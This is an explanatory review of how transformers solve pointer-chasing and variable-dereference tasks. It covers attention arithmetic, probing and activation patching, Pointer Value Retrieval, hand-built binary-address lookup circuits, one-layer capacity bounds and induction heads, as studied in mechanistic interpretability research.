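# Pointer-chasing and variable-dereference tasks as testbeds for interpreting transformer algorithms

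## Addresses, pointers and the parts of a transformer

Dereferencing is a term from computer programming. A program stores a value, such as the number 2, at an address in memory. Elsewhere, it may store the address instead of the value. Programmers call a stored address a pointer, and to dereference a pointer is to follow it to the value. Pointers can lead to other pointers, and pointer chasing means following several in a row to reach a number.

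Researchers test transformers, the type of neural network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, on puzzles like these because they can check how the network gets its answer as well as whether the answer is right. This is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a network's behaviour. An address in these puzzles is a position number, name or label that identifies where a value is.

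Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer on programs built from lines like these:

```
k = 2
j = k
w = j
```

No rule that looks at only one line can work out the value of `w`, because the line that defines `w` contains no number and the line with the number doesn't mention `w`. A model could still guess 2, since it is the only number present. If the line `b = 7` were added, a guess between the two numbers would have an even chance of being right. An extra line like this, which is irrelevant to the question, is called a distractor.

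The sound method is to go from `w` to `j`, from `j` to `k`, and from `k` to 2. Each step is a hop, so this is a three-hop task. The three assignments form a reference chain, and the constant at the end is its root value. In `w = j`, the letter `j` is a pointer because it appears where a value could but only names the next variable to look up.

### How a transformer moves information

A transformer works on tokens, which in these programs are single letters, digits and signs, each at a numbered position. For every position, the network carries a vector (a list of numbers) through all its layers. At the start, the vector encodes little more than the token itself. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, so the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus all the updates so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*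 (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that layers use to pass results to one another and that does no processing itself. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so one position can hold several facts at once, such as its own token, the name its line defines and a number fetched from elsewhere. A fact stays there unless a later layer deletes it.

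A layer has two parts. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately, and attention moves information between positions. Only attention can carry the 2 from the first line to the question, so research on these tasks is mostly about attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer.

From the residual stream at each position, a head computes three vectors. The query encodes what to match. The key encodes what the position offers for matching, and the value vector holds the content that the head copies when query and key match. (A value vector is not the value of a variable, though in these tasks the one often carries the other.) Write $q_t$ for the query at position $t$, $k_i$ and $v_i$ for the key and value vector at position $i$, and $d$ for the number of dimensions in a query or key. The standard formula, which Barez,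 Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give in matrix form, is then

$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{s \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t}\alpha_{t,i}\,v_i .$$

The first expression is the softmax, which turns match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The second takes the weighted average of the value vectors, and the matrix $W_O$ writes the result back into the residual stream. The condition $i \le t$ is the causal mask, which lets a position take in information only from itself and positions to its left.

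Suppose a memory has three cells, with label `a` holding 2, `b` holding 5 and `c` holding 7, and the task is to find what `a` holds. Let $d = 4$. The query for `a` is (4, 0, 0, 0), and the keys are (2, 0, 0, 0) for `a`, (0, 2, 0, 0) for `b` and (0, 0, 2, 0) for `c`. The dot products are 8, 0 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives scores of 4, 0 and 0, and the exponentials are 54.6, 1 and 1. The cell for `a` gets a weight of 54.6/56.6, about 96.5%, and the other two get just under 1.8% each, so the head's output is nearly a copy of what `a` holds.

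Attention only approximates looking up a single memory cell, because softmax weights never reach zero. The lookup gets harder as the memory grows, since the wrong cells together take more of the weight. If the matching cell scores 4 and every other cell scores 0, the matching cell gets 96.5% of the weight among three cells but about 36% among 100. Its score would have to rise to about 7.9 to restore the 96.5% share.

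Following a chain of lookups one hop at a time takes at least one attention layer per hop. All heads in a layer read the same residual stream in parallel, so no head can use what another head in its layer retrieves. If one head copies `j` to the question about `w`, only heads in later layers can then query for `j`.

The hops can happen at different positions in the text. The question's position could do all of them. Alternatively, the second line could copy the 2 from the first, and one layer later the third line could copy it from the second, so that the question only has to read the answer from the third line. Both methods return 2, but the line-by-line method fails if the order of the lines is reversed, because the mask keeps `w = j` from reading the lines below it.

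### Why researchers use artificial tasks

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". The answer, Rome, comes from the network's weights, and nobody can write down in advance the steps that should produce it. The prompt also mixes several things: it is in English, it concerns a particular landmark, and it makes a statement about a location. A dereference task, by contrast, puts everything needed to find the answer in the input. The researcher therefore knows which tokens matter, and in what order, before examining the network, and can compare what the network does with that.

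Because the programs' contents are random, a model cannot rely on memorised answers. The three-line program alone has 156,000 versions if its names are distinct letters and its root value is a single digit, and names carry no meaning from one program to the next. A model can still use shortcuts, though. In the programs of Wu and colleagues, the root value of a long chain tended to be near the top, and for a good part of training their model scored 56%, largely by copying a number from one of the first two lines.

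The tasks are also easy to edit. Changing `k = 2` to `k = 7` makes the right answer 7 and leaves every other token the same. The causal experiments described below depend on having such a minimally different program, called a counterfactual input.

Researchers can adjust several aspects of a task's difficulty separately. Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, build programs from a chosen number of chains, each with a chosen number of assignments. Longer chains require more hops. Adding chains adds distractors and lowers the expected score from guessing among the root values, which is a half with two chains and a third with three. In tasks with a table of stored values, the table's size also affects difficulty because of the softmax arithmetic.

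This control makes the tasks less like natural language. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) objects that many synthetic data sets are flat or sequential and lack the nested, recursive structure of language. A list of assignments is flat in this sense. Elhage and colleagues defend starting with small models on practical grounds. They analysed attention-only models with at most two layers, when GPT-3 had 96 layers and also contained MLPs, hoping to find simple patterns that would also appear in larger models.

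### What the measurements can prove

The attention weights in the formula form a table with a row for each reading position, and a plot of that table is an attention map. If a head at `w` puts most of its weight on `j`, that is only a fair hint about the route. The map shows where the head read but not what it copied, and the residual stream at `j` may already hold material from an earlier line. Barez and colleagues also cite earlier work in which attention weights correlated only weakly with causal importance.

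A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to recover a fact from a vector. For example, they might collect the residual-stream vectors at the question's position after a given layer, from thousands of programs, and fit a linear classifier to predict the root value. If the classifier succeeds on new programs, the root value is present at that depth, though the network may not use it there. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes recovered a linguistic feature about as well from models trained on control data, where the feature did not help with the task, as from models trained on the main data. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that removing features the probe shared with the model flipped the model's output much more than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

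In dereference tasks, if a vector holds the whole list of assignments, a sufficiently flexible probe could follow the chain itself, so its success would not show that the network had done so. Linear probes reduce this risk, as do control tasks, which a probe can solve only by memorising. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews these control tasks. A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, because the vector may encode it in a form the probe cannot read.

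Researchers have to intervene on a network to show that it uses a component. In ablation, they overwrite the component's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and measure the drop in accuracy. A large drop means that the network needs the component on those inputs. But a vector of zeros may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive, so the drop may come from general damage, for instance to the ability to output a digit at all. The absence of a drop is also ambiguous, because other components can compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when the head that normally does a job is removed, and cite a case where the backup made up about 70% of the missing contribution.

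Activation patching is more selective and suits dereference tasks well. For the three-line program, we first run its copy with `k = 7` and save the activations. We then run the original, but overwrite the vector at one layer and position with the saved one. If the answer changes from 2 to 7, that vector was carrying the root value towards the output. Repeating this over all layers and positions maps the value's route.

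The map shows only what differs between the two programs. A head that establishes that `w` leads to `k` has the same output whether `k` is 2 or 7, so swapping that output changes nothing and the head does not appear on the map. Finding it requires a different edit that redirects a pointer, for example from `j = k` to `j = b`. Jin and colleagues make both kinds of edit for this purpose.

The direction of the copying also matters. We can call one program clean and the other corrupted. If copying a corrupted activation into the clean run breaks the answer, the clean activation was necessary. If copying a clean activation into the corrupted run repairs the answer, it was sufficient, given everything else in that run. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show how much the results of these two tests can differ. When an output needs both component A and component B, corrupting either one breaks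 the output, but repairing A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. When either component is enough, repairing one restores the output, but corrupting only one does nothing. Chains of lookups tend towards the first pattern, since a later head depends on an earlier one, and backup heads produce the second.

Even a clean patching result holds only for the kind of prompt the researchers tested. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains a further weakness of patching only part of a vector, whether a single direction or a small subspace. One direction may differ between the two prompts but have no effect downstream, while another may be able to steer the output but have the same activation in both prompts. Patching along a mixture of the two can then change the answer through a path that the network was not using. Barez and colleagues also report that a circuit (a set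 of components that together produce a behaviour) typically accounts for only 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

### Three senses of transfer

These methods work best on small models that researchers train themselves, but most interest is in large pretrained ones. The claim that a finding carries over from the small models to the large ones can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

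A large model can match a small one in behaviour, solving the same tasks and failing at about the same chain lengths. Accuracy scores are enough to test this. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) tests small transformers trained from scratch and five pretrained language models on largely the same tasks. Equal scores would not show whether a model follows the chain at the question's position or resolves each line in turn at that line's own position. Unequal scores do not settle how the models work either. Jin and colleagues found that pretrained models that fail on long chains could follow far longer ones after a small add-on was trained at a single layer, with all the original weights frozen, so much of the mechanism was apparently already there.

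The claim can also be that the internal mechanism is the same in both models, which requires a criterion for sameness. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so the criterion cannot be that both models use, for example, head 3 in layer 5. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests comparing what a component does, how it interacts with other components, how deep in the network it sits and which region of weight space it occupies. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where models converge on the same algorithm, from strong universality, where their internal representations also converge, and find better evidence for the weak form. For reference chains, weak universality is the sensible standard. It requires both models to perform the same lookups in the same order at the same kinds of position, with interventions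 in both to confirm it.

In the remaining sense, models share a course of learning if the ability appears through similar stages or at a similar point in training. Testing this requires saved checkpoints, which are published for the Pythia family of open language models. Trott followed Pythia heads that attend to the previous token, using nine random seeds at each of four model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. These heads tended to emerge at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, and somewhat earlier in the larger models. Their depth in the network varied much more. Such heads can therefore emerge at similar times but at different depths, at least in models trained on the same data and measured only by their attention patterns.

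*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) presents attention maps from three points in the training of Pythia-1.4B, on reference chains such as `a = 42; b = a`. Attention to the preceding link formed later and less fully in code than in equivalent English sentences. The study covers one model and includes no interventions, so it is weak evidence about how the model learned to dereference, but it gives some reason to doubt that a network trained only on assignments learns on the same schedule as one trained on ordinary text.

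## Reading one value at a numbered position

The simplest dereference task requires a single hop and uses position numbers as addresses. The model only has to find the numbered position and copy the value there, without matching names or following a chain.

### Pointer Value Retrieval

Zhang, Raghu and colleagues (2021), in *Pointer Value Retrieval*, gave neural networks rows of 11 digits. The first digit is a pointer to one of the other ten, which are numbered from 0. If the row begins with 3, the answer is the digit at position 3, which is the fifth digit of the row. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers treat indirection (following an instruction about where to look) as a component of human reasoning. A network that answers by matching a row to similar training examples should do badly, because two rows that differ only in the pointer usually have different answers.

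In harder versions, the pointer selects a window of neighbouring digits, and the answer is a function of those digits. The main experiments used the sum modulo 10, which is the last digit of the sum. Changing any one digit in the window changes the answer, so wider windows make the task more sensitive to small changes in the input. With the minimum or maximum, by contrast, the task gets easier as the window grows.

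Zhang and colleagues compared four networks on these rows: two plain MLPs with 1.4 and 5.1 million parameters, a four-layer transformer with 8.4 million, and an MLP-Mixer with 8.5 million, which mixes positions through fully connected layers instead of attention. The smaller MLP perfectly fitted training sets of every size from about 100 to a million examples, but its test accuracy stayed at chance until the training set passed a threshold, then jumped to 100%. Wider windows raised the threshold. The transformer and especially the Mixer needed far less data. For a digit and its $m$ neighbours, the Mixer needed roughly $5 \times 10^{m+3}$ examples, or 5,000 for a single digit and 500,000 for a window of three. Parameter count probably doesn't explain the gap, since the two MLPs performed about equally well.

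Much of the difficulty came from the pointer. When the researchers fixed it at 0, so that the network always read the same window, the Mixer could learn from several orders of magnitude fewer examples. The Mixer has no attention, yet it did best, ahead of the transformer, on a task that seems well suited to attention. High accuracy on a pointer task is therefore not evidence that a network solves it by an attention lookup.

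Accuracy on ordinary test data also can't rule out that the Mixer memorised a table. With ten pointers and $m+1$ digits in the window, a task has $10^{m+2}$ combinations that matter, and the Mixer saw each about 50 times. Zhang and colleagues tested for memorisation by withholding some combinations from training, and got opposite results in two experiments.

One experiment used two-by-two grids of handwritten digits. The top-left digit was the pointer, and the values 0–3, 4–6 and 7–9 pointed to the top right, bottom left and bottom right, respectively. During training, the digits 1–3 never appeared at the top right, and the researchers withheld other digits from the other two corners. The test set contained only the withheld placements. Two convolutional image networks reached 100% accuracy in training but scored below chance on the test. A pointer of 0, for example, never occurred with an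 answer of 1, 2 or 3 in training, so the networks learned to rule out those answers for that pointer.

In the other experiment, which used rows of digits, the researchers withheld the sequence 0, 1 from two-digit windows and 0, 1, 2 from three-digit windows, and then withheld the permutations as well. Runs that trained successfully scored 100% on the withheld windows, even with all permutations missing. The two experiments probably differ because withholding a window leaves every sum possible. The digits 0 and 1 add up to 1, but so do 5 and 6 modulo 10, so the model can't use the pointer to rule out answers. The success is evidence against a memorised table, but Zhang and colleagues left out runs that failed to train, which introduces a selection effect.

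### What theory says about learning to follow a pointer

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, studied a version in which all the digits are bits. The first $p$ bits are a binary pointer that selects a window of $w$ bits. They proved a limit on gradient descent, the standard training method, in terms of noise stability. Noise stability is the average of $f(X)f(Y)$, where the bits and the answer $f$ are written as +1 and −1, $X$ is a random input, and $Y$ is $X$ with each bit flipped with probability $\delta$. If it shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in the input size, gradient descent cannot learn the function (strictly, a version padded with irrelevant bits) in reasonable time on a randomly initialised network of reasonable size.

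For windows that return their parity, the two-valued counterpart of the sum modulo 10, the stability is easy to work out. If a pointer bit flips, $X$ and $Y$ select different windows, and the products average to zero. If no pointer bit flips, every flipped bit in the window reverses the answer. The result is

$$\text{Stab}_\delta = (1-\delta)^p\,(1-2\delta)^w .$$

Stability therefore falls exponentially with the window's width, which fits what Zhang and colleagues found for sums. It falls much more slowly with the size of the memory, because $p$ pointer bits can address $2^p$ cells. For a single-bit window, the theorem gives no reason to expect gradient descent to fail.

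Abbe and colleagues also studied what a network learns when one input bit has the same value throughout training. Take a one-bit pointer $x_1$ and two cells $x_2$ and $x_3$, again with +1 and −1 as values. The correct function is

$$f = \tfrac{1+x_1}{2}\,x_2 + \tfrac{1-x_1}{2}\,x_3 = \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_1x_2 + \tfrac12 x_3 - \tfrac12 x_1x_3 .$$

Suppose $x_2$ is always +1 in training. The term $x_1x_2$ then equals $x_1$ in every example, so the data can't tell the network which to use. Abbe and colleagues' hypothesis is that networks prefer products of fewer bits. This network would learn $x_1$, and so would output +1 whenever the pointer selects the frozen cell, whatever the cell holds. Under this hypothesis, the error on unrestricted inputs equals a quantity called the frozen bit's influence, which is the probability that flipping the bit changes the correct answer. With eight cells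 and single-bit windows, each cell has an influence of 1/8. The network would get 1/16 of answers wrong, since half the time the frozen cell holds its familiar value anyway. (The two numbers agree because the error measure is half the mean squared difference, which charges 2 for a wrong sign.)

They tested the prediction on a three-bit pointer with majority votes over windows of three, freezing each memory bit in turn and averaging 40 runs. The errors of an MLP and a transformer came close to the influence, and an MLP-Mixer followed the same pattern with an offset. These results make it doubtful that the transformer had learned one general rule for reading any cell, since such a rule would have worked on the frozen cell too. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) extends the idea and works out which lowest-degree function fits a restricted data set.

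Another extension, Conditional PVR, turns the task into pointer chasing. In *Adaptivity and Modularity for Efficient Generalization Over Task Complexity* (2023), every number can serve as a pointer or a value, and the number of hops varies between examples.

### A memory of bits and a binary address

In the original rows of digits, the whole address is one token. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single attention layer can do the lookup in this case. In the paper's task, a sequence of $N$ symbols is followed by one token with a position number, so the query at that last token can encode the complete address. The construction gives each position a code vector whose dot product with itself is at least 3/4 and with any other code at most 1/4. About $\log N$ dimensions are enough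 for $N$ such codes. If the query is the right code multiplied by $\eta$, the right position gets at least $1/(1+Ne^{-\eta/2})$ of the attention, so $\eta = 2\ln(3N)$ gives it at least three quarters. A recurrent network reads the sequence into a fixed-size state before it sees the address, so it needs a state whose size grows in proportion to $N$.

The task changes when the address takes up several tokens. Towell (2026), in *Attention Is a Learned Pointer Dereference*, gives a transformer a string of memory bits followed by an address in binary, and the correct output is the memory bit at that address. With eight cells, an input could be

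```
memory   0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1
address  1 0 1
```

Address 101 refers to cell 5, counting from 0, and that cell holds 0. The model answers at the last position, which holds the final 1 of the address. The other two address bits are at earlier positions, so the model has to collect them first. Two attention layers can perform the lookup as follows.

Each address bit can be represented as a sign, +1 for a 1 and −1 for a 0, so that 101 becomes (+1, −1, +1). In layer 1, three heads at the last position each attend to a different address position and copy the sign there into a separate coordinate of the residual stream. A single head that attended evenly to the whole address would lose information, because it would copy only the average sign, which is the same for 101, 110 and 011. But one head is enough if its attention weights are uneven. With weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, every address gives a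 different number (3/7 for 101), which the MLP in layer 1 can turn back into three signs.

In layer 2, a head at the last position uses the collected signs as its query, multiplied by a factor $b$ that sets how sharply it attends. Each memory cell's key is the cell's number written in signs, which the model can derive from the cell's position. For example, cell 5 has the key (+1, −1, +1), and its value vector holds the stored bit. We can assume the keys at the address positions give very low scores, so the head attends almost entirely to the memory cells.

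This is a two-stage aggregation, in which one layer collects the address and a later layer uses it to fetch the value. Here the output of the layer-1 heads becomes part of a later head's query, an arrangement known as query composition. (An earlier head can also prepare the keys, which is useful when cells have labels instead of numbers.)

The attention on the right cell has an exact formula. For an address of $n$ bits, a cell whose number differs from the address in $h$ bits has $n-h$ agreeing signs and $h$ disagreeing ones, so its score is $b(n-2h)$. There are $\binom{n}{h}$ such cells. (The division by $\sqrt{d}$ in the standard attention formula only rescales $b$.) The right cell has $h=0$, and its share of the attention is

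$$\alpha = \frac{e^{bn}}{\sum_{h=0}^{n}\binom{n}{h}e^{b(n-2h)}} = \frac{e^{bn}}{(e^{b}+e^{-b})^n} = \left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-2b}}\right)^{n} .$$

The middle step is the binomial theorem. Each address bit multiplies the share by the same factor, which is 0.982 when $b=2$.

In the eight-cell example with $b=2$, cell 5 scores 6 and gets 94.7% of the attention. Cells 1, 4 and 7 each differ from it in one bit, score 2 and get about 1.7%. These three cells happen to hold a 1, while cell 5 holds a 0, so nearly all the attention to other cells raises the output above the correct value. The head returns about 0.05, which an MLP that rounds to the nearest bit turns into the correct 0.

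With a ten-bit address (1,024 cells), the same $b$ puts 83.4% of the attention on the right cell. The lookup would still be reliable, because rounding always works when that share is above one half. Increasing $b$ from 2 to about 2.6 restores the original 94.7%. The circuit's size also scales well, since the address needs only one coordinate per bit.

This circuit would also pass the frozen-cell test, because the layer-2 head copies whatever bit the selected cell holds and uses the same matrices for every cell. It would read a cell correctly even if that cell had always held a 1 in training.

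### Whether one layer could do it

Towell argues that one attention layer is not enough because of its structure, not its capacity. In the first layer, the query at the last position depends only on that position's own token. That query may encode the final address bit but not the others, so the head cannot use the other bits to select which cell to attend to.

The premise is right, but the conclusion needs another assumption. A one-layer model doesn't have to attend to the right cell. It can copy everything to the last position and let the MLP choose. For eight cells, this takes 11 heads, one for each memory bit and address bit, and each writes a sign into its own coordinate. The MLP then needs one hidden unit per cell. Let $a$ be the address in signs, $c_j$ the number of cell $j$ in signs, and $s_j$ the sign of the bit that it stores. The unit for cell $j$ computes

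$$\max(0,\; a\cdot c_j + s_j - 3) .$$

If the address matches cell $j$ and the cell holds a 1, the sum is 3 + 1 − 3 = 1. If any of the four signs is wrong, the sum drops by at least 2 and the unit outputs 0. Adding up the eight units' outputs gives the addressed bit.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) make the general point, in a footnote to *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, that depth offers no advantage if the embedding has as many dimensions as the input has tokens. A transformer can then gather the entire input into one vector, and an MLP that can compute any function can compute the answer from that vector. They exclude this case from their results on longer chains, where depth matters more.

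A narrow model is different. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024), by the same three authors, proves this for a closely related task, in which the model must find the previous occurrence of the current token and output the token that came after it. The proof converts a transformer into a communication protocol between two parties, and it adapts easily to looking up a value in memory by its address.

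Suppose Alice knows the $N$ memory bits and Bob knows the address. Alice may send Bob one message, and Bob must then name the addressed bit. Since Alice doesn't know which bit he'll need, her message must convey all of them, which takes at least $N$ bits. To apply this to a transformer, we fix the last address bit so that both of them know the final token and its query. Half the cells remain possible, so Alice must send at least $N/2$ bits.

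Suppose a one-layer transformer solves the task. For each head, Alice can compute the weighted average of the value vectors over the memory positions and the logarithm of the total unnormalised weight. She sends these numbers to Bob, who adds the contributions from the address positions, finishes the softmax, runs the MLP and reads off the answer. With $h$ heads, $m$ dimensions and $p$ bits of precision per number, the length of her message is proportional to $hmp$, so $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $N$. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) uses the same method to obtain a bound for one-layer models that have to find where an edge leads in a graph.

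So the obstacle to one layer is capacity. One layer has to bring the whole memory to the last position, while two layers can use a small number of coordinates that grows with $\log N$. With four heads of 16 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, $hmp$ is 1,024, so the bound barely constrains toy memories of a few dozen cells. If a one-layer model fails to learn a task that small, the cause may well be training.

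### Why larger memories needed a third layer

Towell explained the task and also trained transformers on it. When the memory was small, the attention maps of a two-layer model showed that one layer gathered the address and the next put most of its attention weight on the addressed cell, as expected. When he enlarged the memory, the two-layer model got stuck slightly above chance. Widening the model or training it longer didn't help, but adding a third layer did, with the width and training budget unchanged.

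This is a teaching text on a personal site, and Towell doesn't present it as new research. He describes the stall but doesn't report the memory size, the accuracies or the number of runs. The demonstration uses his library scratchnn. According to *A Network Computes Numbers. The Loss Decides What They Mean* (2026), he wrote it in pure Python for readability rather than speed, so training that counts as long in that setting may be short by ordinary standards. The finding is a good reason to run the experiment at a larger scale, but it is weak evidence about transformers in general.

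Towell argues that a larger memory needs a sharper and more fully assembled query than two layers can build. The hand-built solution above shows that two layers can represent such a query, which needs one more sign each time the memory doubles and only a little more sharpness. The stall looks more like a failure of gradient descent to find a solution that the architecture permits, a distinction Towell draws on his series page, *Inductive Biases in Neural Networks*.

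Part of the difficulty may be that early progress on the task raises accuracy so little. A model that ignores the address can still beat chance by answering with whichever bit is more common in the memory. With eight random cells, that strategy is right 63.7% of the time. Using one address bit narrows the search to four cells and raises the accuracy to 68.8%, two bits give 75%, and all three give 100%. With 1,024 cells, the same strategy starts at about 51.2%, and the first address bit adds only half a percentage point. Gradient descent would then have only a weak signal for learning to gather the address, and the model would stay just above chance, as Towell's did. But the three-layer model faced the same difficulty and succeeded, so this can't be the full explanation.

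The number of heads might explain the rest. In the hand-built circuit, layer 1 has a head for every address bit. A model with fewer heads has to pack several bits into one head's output using uneven weights. Three bits give eight possible numbers spaced 2/7 apart, while ten bits give 1,024 numbers spaced 2/1,023 apart, which would be hard to learn and decode. A third layer avoids the problem. The first MLP can write each address bit into a separate coordinate according to its place in the address. One head in layer 2 can then gather all the bits with even weights, and layer 3 fetches the value. Extra width would not help if the number of heads stayed the same.

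This account is speculative but testable. It predicts that a two-layer model with one head per address bit should get past the stall, or at least train more easily than one with few heads. If it still fails where a three-layer model succeeds, the cause must lie elsewhere in the training process. Another test would start a two-layer model from the hand-built weights with a little noise added. If training kept the solution, the difficulty would be in finding it. The noise-stability theorem of Abbe and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, since it does not imply that a single-bit lookup is hard to learn.

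### When the attention map stops showing the lookup

In a follow-up post, *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* (2026), Towell examined the deeper model. When he flipped the addressed memory bit, the output changed with it about 99.5% of the time. Flipping any other memory bit changed the output about 0.5% of the time. Towell concludes that the model reads only the addressed cell.

The flip test shows what the output depends on, which is almost the same as showing that the model is accurate. The flipped input is another ordinary example of the task, so any model that answers both versions correctly will pass, including the one-layer network that copies the whole memory and selects with an MLP. The test therefore doesn't show how the value gets from the cell to the output.

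The attention maps didn't show the route either. For most addresses in the larger memory, the final position put little extra attention on the correct cell, even though the answer was almost always right. Attention weights alone don't determine how much a cell contributes, because each weight multiplies a value vector. A large weight contributes almost nothing if the head's value matrix maps the cell's content to nearly zero, and a small weight can contribute a lot if the value vector is large.

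Several heads can also share a lookup in a way that no single attention map shows. In an invented example, which does not describe Towell's model, one head puts 30% of its attention on cell 5 and 10% on each of the other seven cells. A second head puts 12.5% on each of the eight cells, and the model subtracts 0.8 times its output from that of the first. Because 0.8 × 12.5% is 10%, the other seven cells cancel exactly, leaving 20% of the bit in cell 5, which the MLP can scale up to a definite answer. The combined lookup is perfect, although the first head's map shows only a weak preference for cell 5 and the second's shows none.

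Towell traced the bit's route with activation patching, copying the residual stream from a normal run into one with the addressed bit flipped. The positions where this restored the original answer moved from the addressed cell towards the last position over successive layers. In the hand-built two-layer circuit, the same test would restore the answer at cell 5 until layer 2, and at the last position afterwards.

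Towell also tested whether a particular layer refined a lookup that earlier layers had begun, and whether each head handled a different part of the memory. The data refuted both ideas. His remaining explanation was that the extra depth lets the model assemble the query in several stages, and that the fetch is spread over heads and layers.

The patching experiment is better evidence for how the model fetches the value than for how it forms the query, because both runs had the same address. Tracing the query would require changing the address. In the eight-cell example, changing it from 101 to 111 moves the target from cell 5 to cell 7 and changes the answer from 0 to 1. Patching each address position and the last position after every layer would then show when the changed bit reaches the query. If the model assembles its query in stages, repeating this for each address bit should show the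 bits arriving at different layers, or coming together at an intermediate position before they reach the last one.

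## Finding a value by its label with two attention layers

Programs usually refer to stored values by name, not by position number. When a model that has read `k = 2` reaches `k` again, that position already holds the whole address, so the model doesn't need to gather it from other tokens. The difficulty is in matching this address to the stored value, because the starting vector of the token `2` contains nothing that connects it with `k`.

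A pair of attention heads in different layers can make that connection. The later head, called an induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. In text of the form "... a b ... a", it predicts b. Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in 2021, in small language models trained on ordinary text.

### How an induction head works

In the sequence `k 2 j 7 k`, a list of assignments without the equals signs, the next token should be 2. Suppose the residual stream at each position has one set of coordinates for the token at that position and a second set, initially empty, for the token to its left.

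In layer 1, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and copies the token there into the second set. The residual stream then holds:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own token | k | 2 | j | 7 | k |
| Copied from the left | – | k | 2 | j | 7 |

In layer 2, the induction head at position 5 forms its query from the token at that position, `k`. The keys come from the bottom row, so the only match is position 2. Position 1 also holds a `k`, but in coordinates that aren't part of the keys. The value vectors come from the top row, so the head copies the 2 to position 5 and makes it the likely next token.

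The same steps can be written as a formula. Let $e_i$ be the vector of the token at position $i$, and let $P$ be the matrix through which the previous-token head writes $e_{i-1}$ into position $i$. The induction head's key there is $W_K(e_i + Pe_{i-1})$. With the query $W_Q e_t$ at the last position $t$, the match score is

$$q_t\cdot k_i = e_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, e_i \;+\; e_t^\top \left(W_Q^\top W_K P\right) e_{i-1} .$$

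The first term compares the current token with the token at position $i$, and must be small for an induction head. The second compares the current token with the one before position $i$, and the matrix in brackets must give a high score whenever those two tokens are the same. This rule doesn't depend on which tokens often occur together in the training text, so it should also work on random sequences. Repeating the lookup, with each retrieved token as the next label, is called k-hop induction and requires more layers.

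### Preparing the keys instead of the query

In the binary-address circuit, the first layer prepared the query, because the address was spread over several tokens. An induction head instead uses key composition, in which an earlier head's output becomes part of a later head's keys.

One previous-token head can label the whole memory because every position performs the same step in parallel, so a longer list of assignments needs no extra heads. A longer binary address, however, needs either more heads or finer packing of the bits. The labels are in place before the model processes the question.

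Token order matters because of the causal mask. If each value came before its label, as in `2 k 7 j k`, the token `2` could not attend to the `k` on its right. The first head could instead copy each value to its label's position. A later head would then attend from the final `k` to the first `k`, because the tokens match, and copy the 2 stored there. This is value composition, because the earlier head's output is what the later head copies.

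Query composition can also produce the behaviour of an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of such a mechanism in GPT-2. In the sequence `k 2 j 7 k`, a head in an earlier layer would attend from position 5 to the first `k` and copy its position, 1. The induction head would shift this by one and attend to position 2. Position 5 then holds a pointer in the strict sense, a stored address that leads to the value. Lookbacks, a related pattern in larger pretrained models, also involve copied addresses. The method requires position information in the residual stream, which GPT-2 has. Many later models instead use rotary position encoding, which brings in positions only when a head compares queries with keys.

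The induction head's attention map looks the same under both mechanisms, with most of the weight on position 2. To tell the mechanisms apart, a researcher has to remove the earlier head's contribution from the query alone, and then from the keys alone.

### The evidence from language models

Elhage and colleagues mainly analyzed the weights of a two-layer model without MLPs. They measured how strongly each second-layer head's query, key and value matrices read from the coordinates that each first-layer head wrote to. They found strong key composition between several second-layer heads and a single first-layer head, which attended mostly to the previous token. When they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, the second-layer heads attended to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token, as the theory predicts.

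They also checked the two matrices that the theory requires, one for matching a token to itself and one for copying it. Both should have mainly positive eigenvalues, since such a matrix tends to map a token's vector to something that resembles it. All the induction heads scored near the maximum for both matrices. They later corrected a software error in their composition measurements. Key composition with the previous-token head was still as important, but two of the induction heads also used the output of a head that attended to the last several tokens, so the two-head circuit is a simplification even for this small model.

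Olsson and colleagues then studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's use of earlier text to predict later text. They measured in-context learning as the loss (the penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability) at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th.

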